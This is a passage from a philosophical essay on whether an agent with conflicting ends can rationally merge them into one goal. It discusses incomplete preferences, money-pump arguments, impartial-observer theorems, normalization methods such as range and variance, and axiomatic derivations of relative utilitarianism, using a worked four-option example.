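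Both philosophers give us reason to doubt that coherence requires a single ranking. But an agent that leaves its weights open must accept some odd results. Suppose plan U scores 5 for each end, so its weighted total is 5 at every weight. The agent has no preference between P and U or between Q and U. A fair coin toss between P and Q has expected scores of 5 for A and 6 for B, so its weighted total is more than 5 at every weight in the range. The agent therefore prefers the toss to U, even though the toss can only give it P or Q, and it prefers neither of them to U.

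*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this kind of result is hard to avoid. Negative dominance is the principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. An agent whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options can't satisfy both this principle and the axiom of independence. Giving up negative dominance seems acceptable in the case of U, since the toss is as good as U for A and better for B.

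### Whether a gap makes the agent exploitable

A more practical objection is that an agent with gaps can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose our agent has P+ and a trader offers Q for it. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers P for Q, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. It now has P, which is as good as P+ for A and worse for B, although it could have kept P+ by refusing the first trade. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump.

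This pump doesn't force the agent to lose anything, because the agent may just as well refuse each trade. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this and builds a stronger pump. He first argues that the agent should not have accepted Q. Giving up P+ only to end up with P is irrational, so at least one of the two trades must be irrational. He thinks it can't be the second, because an agent should choose only on the basis of what is still available, and by then P+ is gone. This supports a rule of caution that an agent shouldn't pass up an option if it might end up with something worse and can't end up with anything it prefers.

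The trader then exploits this caution. The agent again has P+, which scores 3 for B. The trader makes up to four offers, one at a time, and stops if the agent accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A slightly worse version of P+ | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | P | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | Q | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | A slightly worse version of Q | 0 | 9.5 |

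The agent reasons backward. At offer 4 it would have no preference between P+ and the worse version of Q, so it might take either. At offer 3, refusing Q might leave it with the worse version of Q and could not lead to anything it prefers to Q, so it would accept Q. At offer 2 it would be choosing between P and Q, and it might take either. At offer 1, refusing would leave it with either P, which is worse than what the trader is offering, or Q, which it doesn't prefer to the offer. So it accepts the first offer and loses half a point for B, although it could have kept P+ by refusing all four.

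Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the agent can protect itself with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-trade pump, an agent that has given up P+ for Q will not take P afterward. This never requires it to act against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer P to Q. The policy also defeats the longer pump. At offer 4 the agent has already refused Q, so it can't take the worse version of Q and keeps P+. At offer 2 it can't take P, because it has refused something better. Refusing the first offer therefore leads either to Q, which is not worse than what the trader offered, or to P+, which is better, so the agent has no reason to accept.

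Sami Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, an agent looks ahead at the plans open to it and never follows one that was already worse than another available plan. He shows that agents with incomplete preferences who follow this rule avoid such losses, even when they are uncertain what will happen.

Gustafsson would object that, under these policies, the agent refuses to trade Q for P because of P+, which it can no longer have. He regards this as giving weight to a sunk cost. The objection would be decisive if the agent preferred P to Q and the policy stopped it from taking P. But the agent's preferences don't settle the choice between P and Q, so it needs some other way to choose. Remembering what it gave up does the agent no harm and saves it from a loss by its own standards, so it is hard to see why it would be irrational.

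A commenter on Petersen's post raised a different worry, arguing that under the policy the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that one sequence of choices doesn't show what the agent would do next time. An agent that gives up P+ for Q and then refuses P seems to prefer Q to P, but it may well take P if offered the two afresh. Petersen grants that the set of acceptable options can shrink when the agent meets options it had never considered, but he proves a limit on how far it can shrink.

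The money pump thus fails to show that an agent must settle on a rate, and even if it succeeded, it would not determine which one. With a weight of 0.4, the agent prefers Q to P+, so it accepts the first trade and refuses the second. With a weight of 0.5, it prefers P+ and never trades. Any weight protects the agent from the pump. Gustafsson also doesn't require the agent to have worked out its preferences in advance. He compares the agent to a calculator, which can produce any sum on request without storing a list of sums. This makes completeness less demanding, but it leaves open which procedure the agent should use.

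### Ways of closing the gap

An agent that still wants to settle its conflict can make its ends more precise before weighing them. The philosophers Henry Richardson and Elijah Millgram have written about this kind of reasoning, in which people work out what a vague end amounts to. Suppose the agent wants "to preserve the wetland". If it decides that this means protecting the birds' breeding grounds, it can build houses on the dry edge and the conflict disappears, but the conflict remains if it decides that every hectare matters.

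Coherence favors the first reading, since the two ends then fit together, but it can't be the only test. In *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2009) points out that people can always make their goals consistent by making them vague or very easy to achieve. She also requires that a more specific goal contribute to the original one. A police department that wants to solve more violent crimes might aim to raise the percentage of sex crimes it solves, and then do so by striking old unsolved cases off the list. Each step makes the goal more specific, but the department solves no additional crimes.

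An agent that knows why it cared about the wetland may find that only one reading of that end fits its reasons. Thinking about its ends then settles the matter without any choice of weights. But its reasons may fit several readings. Edvardsson Björnberg notes that judgments about whether goals fit together often depend on priorities that come from outside the set of goals, and our agent has no such priorities. Specifying the ends can also change the scores, so two agents that start with the same vague ends may end up with different tables as well as different weights.

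Chang has another answer, hybrid voluntarism, which holds that people can create some of their reasons through commitment. If the merits of P and Q leave the choice open, the agent can commit itself to P, and the commitment gives it a new reason to choose P. This helps to explain how a person can make a hard choice and then stand behind it, instead of regarding it as a coin toss. If, after committing, the agent will rank P above Q in every choice, its weight on A must be above 4/9. The range for that weight then narrows from between 1/3 and 2/3 to between 4/9 and 2/3.

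Chang criticizes a simpler version of the idea by the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over an incomparable banana. She replies that if the want is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, so adding it afterward counts it twice. Commitment seems to escape this objection because the new reason did not exist until the agent committed itself. But the agent could equally have committed itself to Q. The commitment can justify what the agent does later, even though nothing about the options required the agent to make it.

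The agent may also have ends about its own ends. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and who admires the balance his friend Gail strikes. Giang could use his wish to be like Gail to decide how much weight to give each of his other ends. But Pettigrew argues that wishes of this kind should not automatically override ordinary ones. If Giang's wish is just one more end, he must also decide how much weight to give it, and he may have conflicting wishes about that.

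This threatens a regress, though not every regress leaves the weight open. Suppose that one higher-order end favors a weight of 2/3 on A and another favors 1/3, and that the agent takes an average, giving the first a weight of *v*. Then *w* = 1/3 + *v*/3. If it knows nothing about *v*, *w* can still be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. Now suppose that it has the same disagreement about *v*, and then about the weight that settles *v*, and so on. Each round cuts the range to a third of its previous width:

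| Rounds of averaging | Lowest weight on A | Highest weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| 3 | 13/27 | 14/27 |

The weight approaches 1/2, and after the third round P beats Q whatever the agent decides later. But this result depends on how far apart the higher-order ends are. If one favors giving A all the weight and the other favors giving it none, *w* equals *v*, and more rounds never narrow the range. The result also depends on averaging, which the agent would need another reason to do. In practice, an agent's reflection stops at a rate, or a way of setting rates, that it has no further end about.

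### Three senses of "arbitrary"

People who call a merged goal arbitrary may mean that it is contingent on the agent's psychology, since a different upbringing or training would have produced a different trade-off rate. They may mean that it is optional, because reason doesn't require it. Or they may mean that it is groundless, because the agent picked it with no reason to favor it over the alternatives.

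Some of these claims can be true when others are false. An agent with a settled weight of 2/3 has a clear ground for choosing P over Q, and given that weight, it is rationally required to choose P, but the weight itself may still be contingent and optional. An agent with a weight of exactly 4/9 has a definite rate, but if it tosses a coin between P and Q, its choice is groundless. An agent that commits to P with no reason to prefer it has a ground for its later choices but had none for the commitment.

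The argument from conflicting ends requires that reason permit the agent to weigh its ends differently, though the weights it has needn't be groundless. Showing that the weights are contingent isn't enough. A person's belief that Paris is in France also depends on her upbringing, but given her evidence, reason requires her to believe it.

Having a settled weight also affects whether an agent would keep its merged goal after thinking about it. Like Gandhi with the pill, an agent with a settled weight of 2/3 has a reason to resist a change to 1/3, because the change would make it choose Q over P. An agent whose weight is open between 1/3 and 2/3 has no such reason when the choice is between P and Q, so it might not mind acquiring a settled weight of 1/3.

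## Giving each end an equal say by choosing a common scale

An agent with no trade-off rate between its ends might try to settle the conflict by weighting them equally. But equal weights can select either P or Q, depending on the unit of B's scores, so the agent first has to put both ends on a common scale. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that different people's utilities also need a shared unit before anyone can add them up.

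### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's second argument for adding up utilities seems to supply the equal weights that his other theorem leaves out. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. If the observer maximizes expected utility, she ranks societies by their members' average utility, so each of *n* people gets a weight of 1/*n*. The essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* reads him as holding that it would be irrational to weight people unevenly.

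To apply this to ends, suppose that a fair coin will decide whether the observer has only end A or only end B, and that she must choose an option before it lands. P gives her an even chance of scoring 10 on A's scale or 2 on B's, an average of 6, while Q gives her an average of 5. If a point means the same on both scales, she chooses P. If she thinks that a point for B is worth two points for A, P averages 7 and Q averages 10, so she chooses Q. The coin is fair in both cases, but it determines only how likely she is to have each end, not how much is at stake for her if she has it.

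The same gap appears in the general proof. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the observer has to place each person's best and worst outcomes on her own scale, and the distance between them then acts as that person's weight. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that stretching some people's utilities more than others' still satisfies every axiom but gives weights other than 1/*n*. He also doubts that impartiality requires equal chances, because someone can be ignorant of who she is without treating every possibility as equally likely.

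Harsanyi thought observers could agree on how to compare people, because the same psychological laws determine what satisfies everyone. He admitted we know very little about these laws. Mongin replies that even two observers who perfectly understood the lives they were comparing might disagree. In his variation on a fable by La Fontaine, a banker would rather be poor and lighthearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried like the banker. Psychological laws are even less help in comparing ends, because an end such as preserving a wetland has no satisfactions to predict.

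In *Extending the Original Position*, Hammond (2013) lets the observer choose her chances of becoming each person, and derives a single ranking that includes comparisons between people. We could learn from such choices how an observer compares A with B, but an agent with a gap between its ends makes no such comparison.

### The principle of equal say

Without a common unit, the agent needs a rule for constructing one. Philosophers have worked on such rules mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person might want to weight each theory's scores by her confidence in it and add them up, but the theories may have no common unit. Total utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average. If we match their units in a world with one person, the options in almost any decision about population differ far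 more in total than in average utilitarianism's scores, so total utilitarianism nearly always prevails, whereas average utilitarianism nearly always prevails if we match them in a world with 10<sup>100</sup> people.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory's best option one score and every theory's worst option another. He compared this to counting every vote equally, however strongly the voters feel. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) report two arguments that this is arbitrary. Sen, discussing the same rule applied to people rather than theories, observed that other scales are just as symmetrical, such as one on which the worst option gets 0 and all the scores add up to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart equalized the best and worst options rather than the best option and the average. If these objections are right, they support the premise that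 no rational consideration selects one merged ranking.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, answer with a principle of equal say, which holds that theories a person is equally confident in should have equal influence over her decisions. They argue that some scales satisfy this principle better than others. More speculatively, they suggest that their methods could also combine incommensurable goods. Their example is a government weighing development programs that make people better off but damage the environment, which is similar to the conflict between the wetland and the town.

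Equal say is harder to defend for ends than for theories. Someone unsure between two theories has a reason to stay neutral, because either might be true, but an agent's ends are not rival answers to a question. Once the theories share a scale, she can also weight each one by her confidence in it. Ends have no comparable source of weights, so an agent may simply care more about one of them. *Moral Uncertainty* grants that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and it seems that one cannot be unfair to an end either.

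The book's defense is that if two theories have no common unit, it makes no sense to say that one of them has more at stake in general, so we need a way of combining them that favors neither. The same reasoning applies to an agent with no trade-off rate between A and B, as long as it wants to favor neither. An agent that already has a rate would have to overrule its own attitudes to give both ends an equal say.

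### Six ways to set the unit

Each of the following methods divides an end's scores by a number that measures how far apart they are, and then adds the results for the different ends. Write *u* for the score an end gives an option and *m* for the mean of all its scores. The divisor is:

- Range: the highest *u* minus the lowest *u*.
- Variance: the square root of the average of (*u* − *m*)². This is the standard deviation, and dividing by it gives every end a variance of 1.
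- Median deviation: the average of |*u* − the median|, where the bars mean that we ignore minus signs.
- Mean difference: the average of |*u* − *u*′|, where *u* and *u*′ are the scores of two options drawn at random, possibly the same one twice.
- Maximum minus mean: the highest *u* minus *m*.
- Mean minus minimum: *m* minus the lowest *u*.

Lockhart proposes the range method. Sepielli's alternative measures spread as the maximum minus the mean, and Sen's amounts to using the mean minus the minimum when every end scores the same number of options. An end that gives every option the same score has no spread to divide by, so its scores stay as they are and don't affect the choice.

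In the four-option example, A's scores are 10, 0, 10 and 0, with a mean of 5. B's are 2, 10, 0 and 2, with a mean of 3.5 and a median of 2. The methods give these results:

| Method | Divisor for A | Divisor for B | P's total | Q's total | Resulting weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 5 | 3.84 | 2.52 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| Median deviation | 5 | 2.5 | 2.80 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
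| Mean difference | 5 | 3.75 | 2.53 | 2.67 | 0.43 |
| Maximum minus mean | 5 | 6.5 | 2.31 | 1.54 | 0.57 |
| Mean minus minimum | 5 | 3.5 | 2.57 | 2.86 | 0.41 |

The last column gives the weight on A's original scores that would have the same effect. P wins when this weight is above 4/9, or about 0.44, so two of the methods select P and four select Q. The weight for variance is only about 0.01 below the threshold.

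The requirement of equal say counts most clearly against the last two methods. Suppose an end has B's preferences in reverse, with scores of 8, 0, 10 and 8. Its scores differ by the same amounts as B's, in the opposite direction, so the two ends should have the same influence. But under maximum minus mean, the divisor is 6.5 for B and 3.5 for its reverse, so the reversed end gets almost twice the weight. Mean minus minimum has the opposite bias. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject both methods for this reason.

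### Equal distance from indifference

An end that scored every option the same would not affect the choice. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose to measure an end's say by the distance from its scores to the nearest set of equal scores. If we treat B's scores as the coordinates of a point, (2, 10, 0, 2), B's say is the distance from that point to the nearest point of the form (*c*, *c*, *c*, *c*).

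With ordinary straight-line distance, we square the four differences, add them up and take the square root. The nearest *c* is the mean, 3.5, and the distance is √(2.25 + 42.25 + 12.25 + 2.25) = √59, or about 7.7. For A, the distance is √100 = 10. The distance is always the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options, which is two here. Putting both ends at the same distance therefore gives them the same variance.

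We could also add up the differences without squaring them, as when we measure a walk along a grid of streets. Raising *c* slightly then brings it closer to every score above it and takes it further from every score below it, so the total is smallest when *c* is the median, with equally many scores on each side. The distance is 20 for A and 10 for B, both four times the median deviation, so this measure leads to the median deviation method. A third measure counts only the largest difference. The best *c* is then halfway between the highest and lowest scores, and the distance is half the range, which leads to Lockhart's method.

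These three measures belong to an infinite family. Each member raises every difference to a power *k*, adds the results and takes the *k*th root. Street distance has *k* = 1, straight-line distance has *k* = 2, and as *k* grows, the result approaches the largest single difference. In the four-option example, Q wins when *k* is 2 and P wins when *k* is 3. The winner changes at about *k* = 2.4.

The case for *k* = 2 is that only straight-line distance treats all directions in the space alike. This requirement is natural in physical space, where we can turn the axes however we like. Here each axis stands for an option, and a turned axis would not stand for anything the agent could choose, so it is hard to see why the requirement should bind someone weighing a wetland against houses. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that straight-line distance is not obviously correct and that the argument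 leaves infinitely many possibilities, though they say mathematical taste might favor one of them.

### Equal voting power

Their second argument borrows from voting theory, which measures a voter's power by the chance that her vote decides the election if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. To apply this to ends, suppose we know nothing about how the agent ranks its options, and we then add a tiny weight *e* on end B. B scores option Q 8 points above option P, so this raises Q by 8*e* relative to P. It changes their order only if P was ahead by less than 8*e*, and when *e* is small, the chance of this is proportional to the 8-point gap.

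The same holds for every pair of options. The chance that B is decisive is therefore proportional to the sum of the gaps between its scores for each pair, which is 8 + 2 + 0 + 10 + 8 + 2 = 30. For A, the sum is 40. To make A and B equally likely to be decisive, we multiply B's scores by 4/3. Q then beats P by 13.3 to 12.7. This is the mean difference method, with the totals in different units.

But some decisions matter more than others. A utilitarian cares much more about getting her way on whether a million people die than on whether someone gets a pinprick. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer to multiply the chance of changing each decision by how much the change would serve the end. Both are proportional to the gap, so their product is proportional to the gap squared. B's squared gaps add up to 236 and A's to 400. Multiplying B's scores by the square root of 400/236, or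 about 1.30, makes the sums equal, and Q beats P by 13.0 to 12.6. The sum of squared gaps is proportional to the variance, so this is the variance method again.

This version measures each end's gain in that end's own units, which is a problem because those units are arbitrary. They solve this by requiring the agent to measure gains on the same scale it uses to make decisions. They prove that, given this requirement and some assumptions about the agent's initial ignorance, only the variance method gives every end equal power.

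Both arguments lead to the conclusion that variance is the best of the statistical methods, and it is the only method that both can support. Their agreement is some evidence for variance, since they start from different ideas. But one reaches variance only if we choose to use straight-line distance, and the other only if we choose to count the stakes. The voting argument also assumes ignorance, which is artificial for an agent that knows both of its ends. Such an agent knows that R and S can't win, yet their scores affect how much say each end gets. With only P and Q in the table, all six methods would produce a tie, so the result depends on which options are included. Axioms for merging ends have to deal with this dependence.

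### An end that divides the options in two

Range normalization has a problem with ends that allow only success or failure. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine Sophie, who has 1 percent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 percent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Under range normalization, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. By this method, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001 percent.

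A smaller example with two equally weighted ends shows how much the other methods help. Suppose an agent has 100 options and wants to keep a promise, which half of the options do. It also wants to build as many houses as possible. One option builds none, one builds 100, 49 build 49 houses and 49 build 51. Now compare the value of keeping the promise with the value of building 51 houses instead of 49:

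| Method | Value of the promise compared with two extra houses |
|---|---|
| Range | 50 times as much |
| Variance | 7 times as much |
| Mean difference | 3 times as much |
| Median deviation | 2 times as much |

The range method sets the value of a house by two extreme options that the agent may never seriously consider. The other methods give more weight to ordinary options, so the promise dominates less. But they still differ by a factor of more than three, and the requirement of equal say doesn't determine which is right. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also find it unclear which of the three gives the best results in examples like this, so they look for more formal arguments.

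### Duplicate options and irrelevant details

Armstrong worked on the same problem with these three philosophers and reached a different verdict. On his account, they found no method that was clearly superior to the others in every way, and the range method, which he considers the crudest, did best on formal properties. His comparison comes to this:

| Method | Same unit for an end and its reverse | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by irrelevant details |
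|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum minus mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean minus minimum | No | No | Yes |

Despite these results, maximum minus mean is the method that appeals most to Armstrong. The mean is what an agent could expect from acting at random, and the maximum is what it could get by acting as well as possible, so the difference measures what an agent with that end can achieve. He sees less reason to consider the worst option, since an agent is not trying to bring it about. This is a reasonable motive for treating an end differently from its reverse, and it weakens the case against the method.

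In the four-option example, counting duplicates changes which option wins under some methods. Suppose the agent discovers that it can carry out Q in two ways that differ in nothing either end cares about, such as flicking a switch left or right. If it counts them as two options, the average of B's scores rises from 3.5 to 4.8 and their standard deviation from 3.84 to 4.31, while the standard deviation of A's scores falls from 5 to 4.90. P now wins under the variance method, by 2.51 to 2.32, and under the other five methods too. If the agent counts the two ways as one option, Q wins under four of the six.

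*Moral Uncertainty* answers this objection by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. If Q has size 1/4, its two versions together also have size 1/4, so every average stays the same. This solves the problem of duplicates, but the agent now has to know each option's size. Suppose one agent gives all four options size 1/4, and another gives Q 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. Both use the variance method and have the same ends, yet the first chooses Q and the second chooses P.

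MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord take the sizes from the probabilities that the agent would assign before it had any evidence. They leave open the old dispute over whether reason fixes those probabilities, but note that on the subjective view the sizes are "a brute psychological fact" about the agent. On that view, the variance method, which was meant to remove arbitrariness from the weights, moves it to the probabilities. Only someone who thinks that rationality fixes the initial probabilities can say that the method gives all rational agents with these ends the same merged goal.

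The last column of Armstrong's table concerns details such as whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer. Suppose the agent will face one of two situations, each with a probability of 1/2. One matters only to A, and the other only to B. The agent chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do in each situation. If it will also learn the star's color before acting in B's situation, it has more policies to choose from, because it can plan one act for red and another for blue. The color doesn't matter to either end. Yet if every policy has the same size, adding these policies makes the variance method give B about 41 percent more weight relative to A. Most of the new policies mix good and bad acts for B, so B's scores are closer together and the method divides them by a smaller number.

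This objection depends on comparing whole policies. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead calculate the variance within each situation the agent might face, then average these variances, weighted by each situation's probability. Splitting B's situation into a red and a blue version, each with probability 1/4, leaves that average unchanged. So a defender of variance can avoid the problem, but has to specify what counts as an option as well as how large each one is.

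Cotton-Barratt also found that under the variance method, in some circumstances, misreporting an end's scores would not further that end. This property would be valuable in an election, but much less so within one mind. As *Moral Uncertainty* observes about moral theories, the person deciding already knows what each theory recommends, so there is no opportunity for misreporting.

### A rule or a family of rules

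Some scales are better than others, because giving each end an equal say rules out those that obviously favor one end, such as the one that multiplies B's scores by 100. If we also require an end and its reverse to have the same unit, we can't use maximum minus mean or mean minus minimum. The four remaining methods give A a weight between 1/3 and 1/2.

In many conflicts, an agent that wants to give its ends an equal say can do so without deciding how to measure an equal say. Suppose the agent can also choose the compromise plan T, which scores 7 for A and 8 for B. Adding T changes the divisors for every method except the range method, but all six methods then choose T.

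Without T, the threshold of 4/9 falls between 1/3 and 1/2, and the agent has to choose between methods. Range selects P, while variance, mean difference and median deviation select Q. Each method applies the same formula to both ends, so anonymity doesn't rule any of them out. Each also gives both ends positive weights, so an agent that uses any of them on a fixed set of options satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Symmetry therefore leaves a family of rules, and the agent can choose any of them without becoming incoherent.

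Someone who thinks rationality requires one particular rule needs a stronger argument than an intuition about influence, unless the agent can do without a common unit, as some bargaining rules allow. Karni and Weymark prove from a strong Pareto condition and an axiom of impartiality that the ends should get equal weights on scales from 0 to 1. This is the range method, and it selects P. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case for equal say instead supports the variance method, which selects Q.

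## Axioms said to single out one rule

Several economists have proved that adding up utilities on scales from 0 to 1 is the only way of merging rankings that meets certain conditions. This method, which they call relative utilitarianism, is the same as the range method, so in the four-option example it gives P a total of 1.2, Q and R 1.0 each, and S 0.2. If reason required these conditions, an agent with only these ends and options would have to choose P.

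R gives end A its best score and end B its worst, and Q does the reverse. An agent that adds up the weighted scores of its ends is indifferent between Q and R only if A's weight is exactly 1/2. For this agent, the only question in dispute is whether reason requires that indifference.

### How the proofs reach equal weights

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, started from a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow showed that if a method of merging group members' rankings always gives a complete and transitive result, respects unanimous preferences, and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, then it lets one member dictate. Independence means that the merged ranking of two options may depend only on how the members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly removed the part of this condition that makes the merged ranking ignore how strongly the members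 prefer one option to another.

*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives a small example of what is wrong with Arrow's condition. One end scores option X at 1 and option Y at 0, the other end scores them the opposite way, and both give option Z the same score, somewhere between 0 and 1. Each end ranks the three options in the same order whatever Z's score is, so Arrow's condition requires the same merged ranking whether Z is nearly worthless or nearly perfect for both ends.

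Dhillon and Mertens's replacement requires only that changing how redundant options rank by each end, while they stay redundant, does not change the merged ranking of the other options. An option is redundant if a single lottery over the other options is equally good for every end. For example, a plan that scores 5 for A and 6 for B is redundant when P and Q are available, because a fair coin toss between P and Q is just as good for both ends. Brandl defends the requirement as a form of consistency, since it makes the agent trade off the ends' utilities in the same way in every case.

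Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derive the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. If one person prefers X to Y exactly as strongly as another prefers Y to X, and everyone else is indifferent, then society must be indifferent too. They measure the strength of a preference on a scale from the person's worst outcome to her best. By that measure, A's preference for R over Q has a strength of 1, and so does B's for Q over R, so the agent must be indifferent between Q and R. The theorem applies directly to the four-option example, but the result depends mostly on the choice of measure. Karni and Weymark call the measure a normative judgment, admit that their arguments for it are contentious, and don't claim to have made a compelling case for relative utilitarianism.

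An earlier proof by Karni compares how well off people are instead of how strongly they prefer things. It assumes that any two people are equally well off if each has a 60 percent chance of their own best outcome and a 40 percent chance of their own worst, and that the same holds for every other probability. *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal 2000) keeps people's preferences fixed and varies the resources they have to divide. Its key axiom, stated in the title, is that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever gets it. Applied to ends, this is the claim that Q and R are equally bad.

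Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, imagine inferring a planner's trade-off rates from the planner's choices. They prove that when each person's utility is scaled from 0 to 1, the rates must be one to one, given three axioms: the rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences, changes in redundant options don't affect it, and the planner treats everyone symmetrically. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover an agent with two ends. Börgers and Choo also call their approach positive, not normative, and say the axioms needn't be plausible as norms for their purpose, so a defender of uniqueness would have to argue separately that they are.

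### Five axioms that cannot hold together

Peitler and Schlag stay closer to Arrow, which makes it easier to see what each assumption contributes. Their five axioms, restated for ends, are:

- Rationality: on every menu, the merged ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Strong Pareto: the merged ranking satisfies the Pareto condition.
- Anonymity: swapping which end has which ranking leaves the merged ranking unchanged.
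- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the ends rank options outside the menu has no effect on the merged ranking of the options on it.
- Menu independence: removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the options that remain.

No rule satisfies all five, and the four-option example shows why. Suppose only Q and R are on the menu. A prefers R and B prefers Q, and the agent may not use information about other options. Anonymity requires the merged ranking to stay the same if the ends swap rankings. But with two options, this swap has the same effect as exchanging the names "Q" and "R". The agent can't prefer either option unless it cares about names, which the axioms also rule out in such cases, so Q and R tie. By the same reasoning, P and Q tie when they are the only options. By menu independence, both ties also hold on the full menu, so P must tie with R there.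 Yet P is as good as R for A and better for B, so the Pareto condition requires the agent to prefer P.

Peitler and Schlag keep the first three axioms as minimal requirements for a planner who is rational, benevolent and impartial, and argue that each of the other two is too strong. They use a case by the economist David Pearce against the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Four of five kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys in outcome X and 1,000 in outcome Y, so they prefer X. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only Y would cure. To see how little the four would gain from X, we have to compare X and Y with other outcomes, such as one in which one of the four dies, even if nobody could bring those outcomes about. They argue against menu independence with Sen's example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two.

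Both of their replacements use the idea of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set of others if, for each end, some lottery over that set is exactly as good. This means no end ranks it above or below everything in the set. The lottery can be different for each end, so an option can be comparable without being redundant. S is comparable to P, Q and R, because it is as good as Q for A and as good as P for B. But it isn't redundant, since no single lottery over the three matches it for both ends. R is not comparable to P, Q and S, because B ranks it below all of them.

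One replacement weakens menu independence, so that removing an option must leave the ranking of the rest unchanged only if that option is comparable to the rest. With the other four axioms unchanged, only one rule remains. This rule, which we can call the menu rule, scores the options by each end, giving 0 to the worst option on the menu and 1 to the best, and then adds the scores. The other replacement restores full menu independence and weakens the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that the agent must disregard options outside the menu only if they are comparable to the rest. Again only one rule remains, which we can call the all-options rule. It also adds scores, but it gives 0 and 1 to the worst and best of all possible options.

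The proofs build on the tie between Q and R. P and S are both comparable to Q and R, so adding them to the menu can't break the tie. A weighted sum in which Q and R tie must give the ends equal weights when each end is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For menus without such a pair, the proofs add imaginary options, each best for one end and worst for all the others.

The four-option example illustrates the theorems' formulas but is too small for the theorems to apply. They require at least 2*n* + 4 possible options for *n* ends, or eight for two ends. For cases with fewer than 2*n* + 1 options, meaning fewer than five for two ends, Peitler and Schlag construct other rules that also satisfy the axioms. Those rules differ in cases where no option is comparable to the rest.

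### When the two rules disagree

The menu rule and the all-options rule agree if every possible option is available. Suppose instead that the agent can conceive of R but cannot carry it out. The totals are then:

| Rule | P | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu rule | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All-options rule | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Without R, B's lowest score is 2, so the menu rule gives P no credit for B, and P ties with Q. The all-options rule still counts R as B's worst case, so P gets 0.2 for B and beats Q. The ranking of P and Q therefore depends on whether R counts, even though no agent with these ends would choose R.

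Peitler and Schlag conclude that there is "no single unifying rule". They recommend the menu rule for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve, and for settings in which utilities have no natural limits. They recommend the all-options rule for policymakers, who often decide on one policy at a time and need those decisions to be consistent. They also warn that a planner who could adjust the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

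This is a problem for the claim that rationality selects one merged goal. The theorems reduce infinitely many possible weightings to two, but an agent still has to decide which axiom to weaken. A defender of uniqueness could answer that a single agent is more like the policymaker, because it makes many decisions over time. If the menu rule makes those decisions inconsistent, only the all-options rule is left.

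### Choices that go in a circle

The menu rule does make them inconsistent. Take an agent with three ends and three plans:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| End 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| End 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| End 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

When only two plans are available, the menu rule gives 1 to each end's preferred plan and 0 to the other, however large or small the gap between them. This amounts to a majority vote among the ends. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

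Variance and the other statistical methods behave the same way if the agent applies them to each menu separately, because when a menu has two options, each method makes the gap between them equal for every end. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that all such methods lead to cycles. They count this as a reason to reject scales set by the menu, though not necessarily a decisive one.

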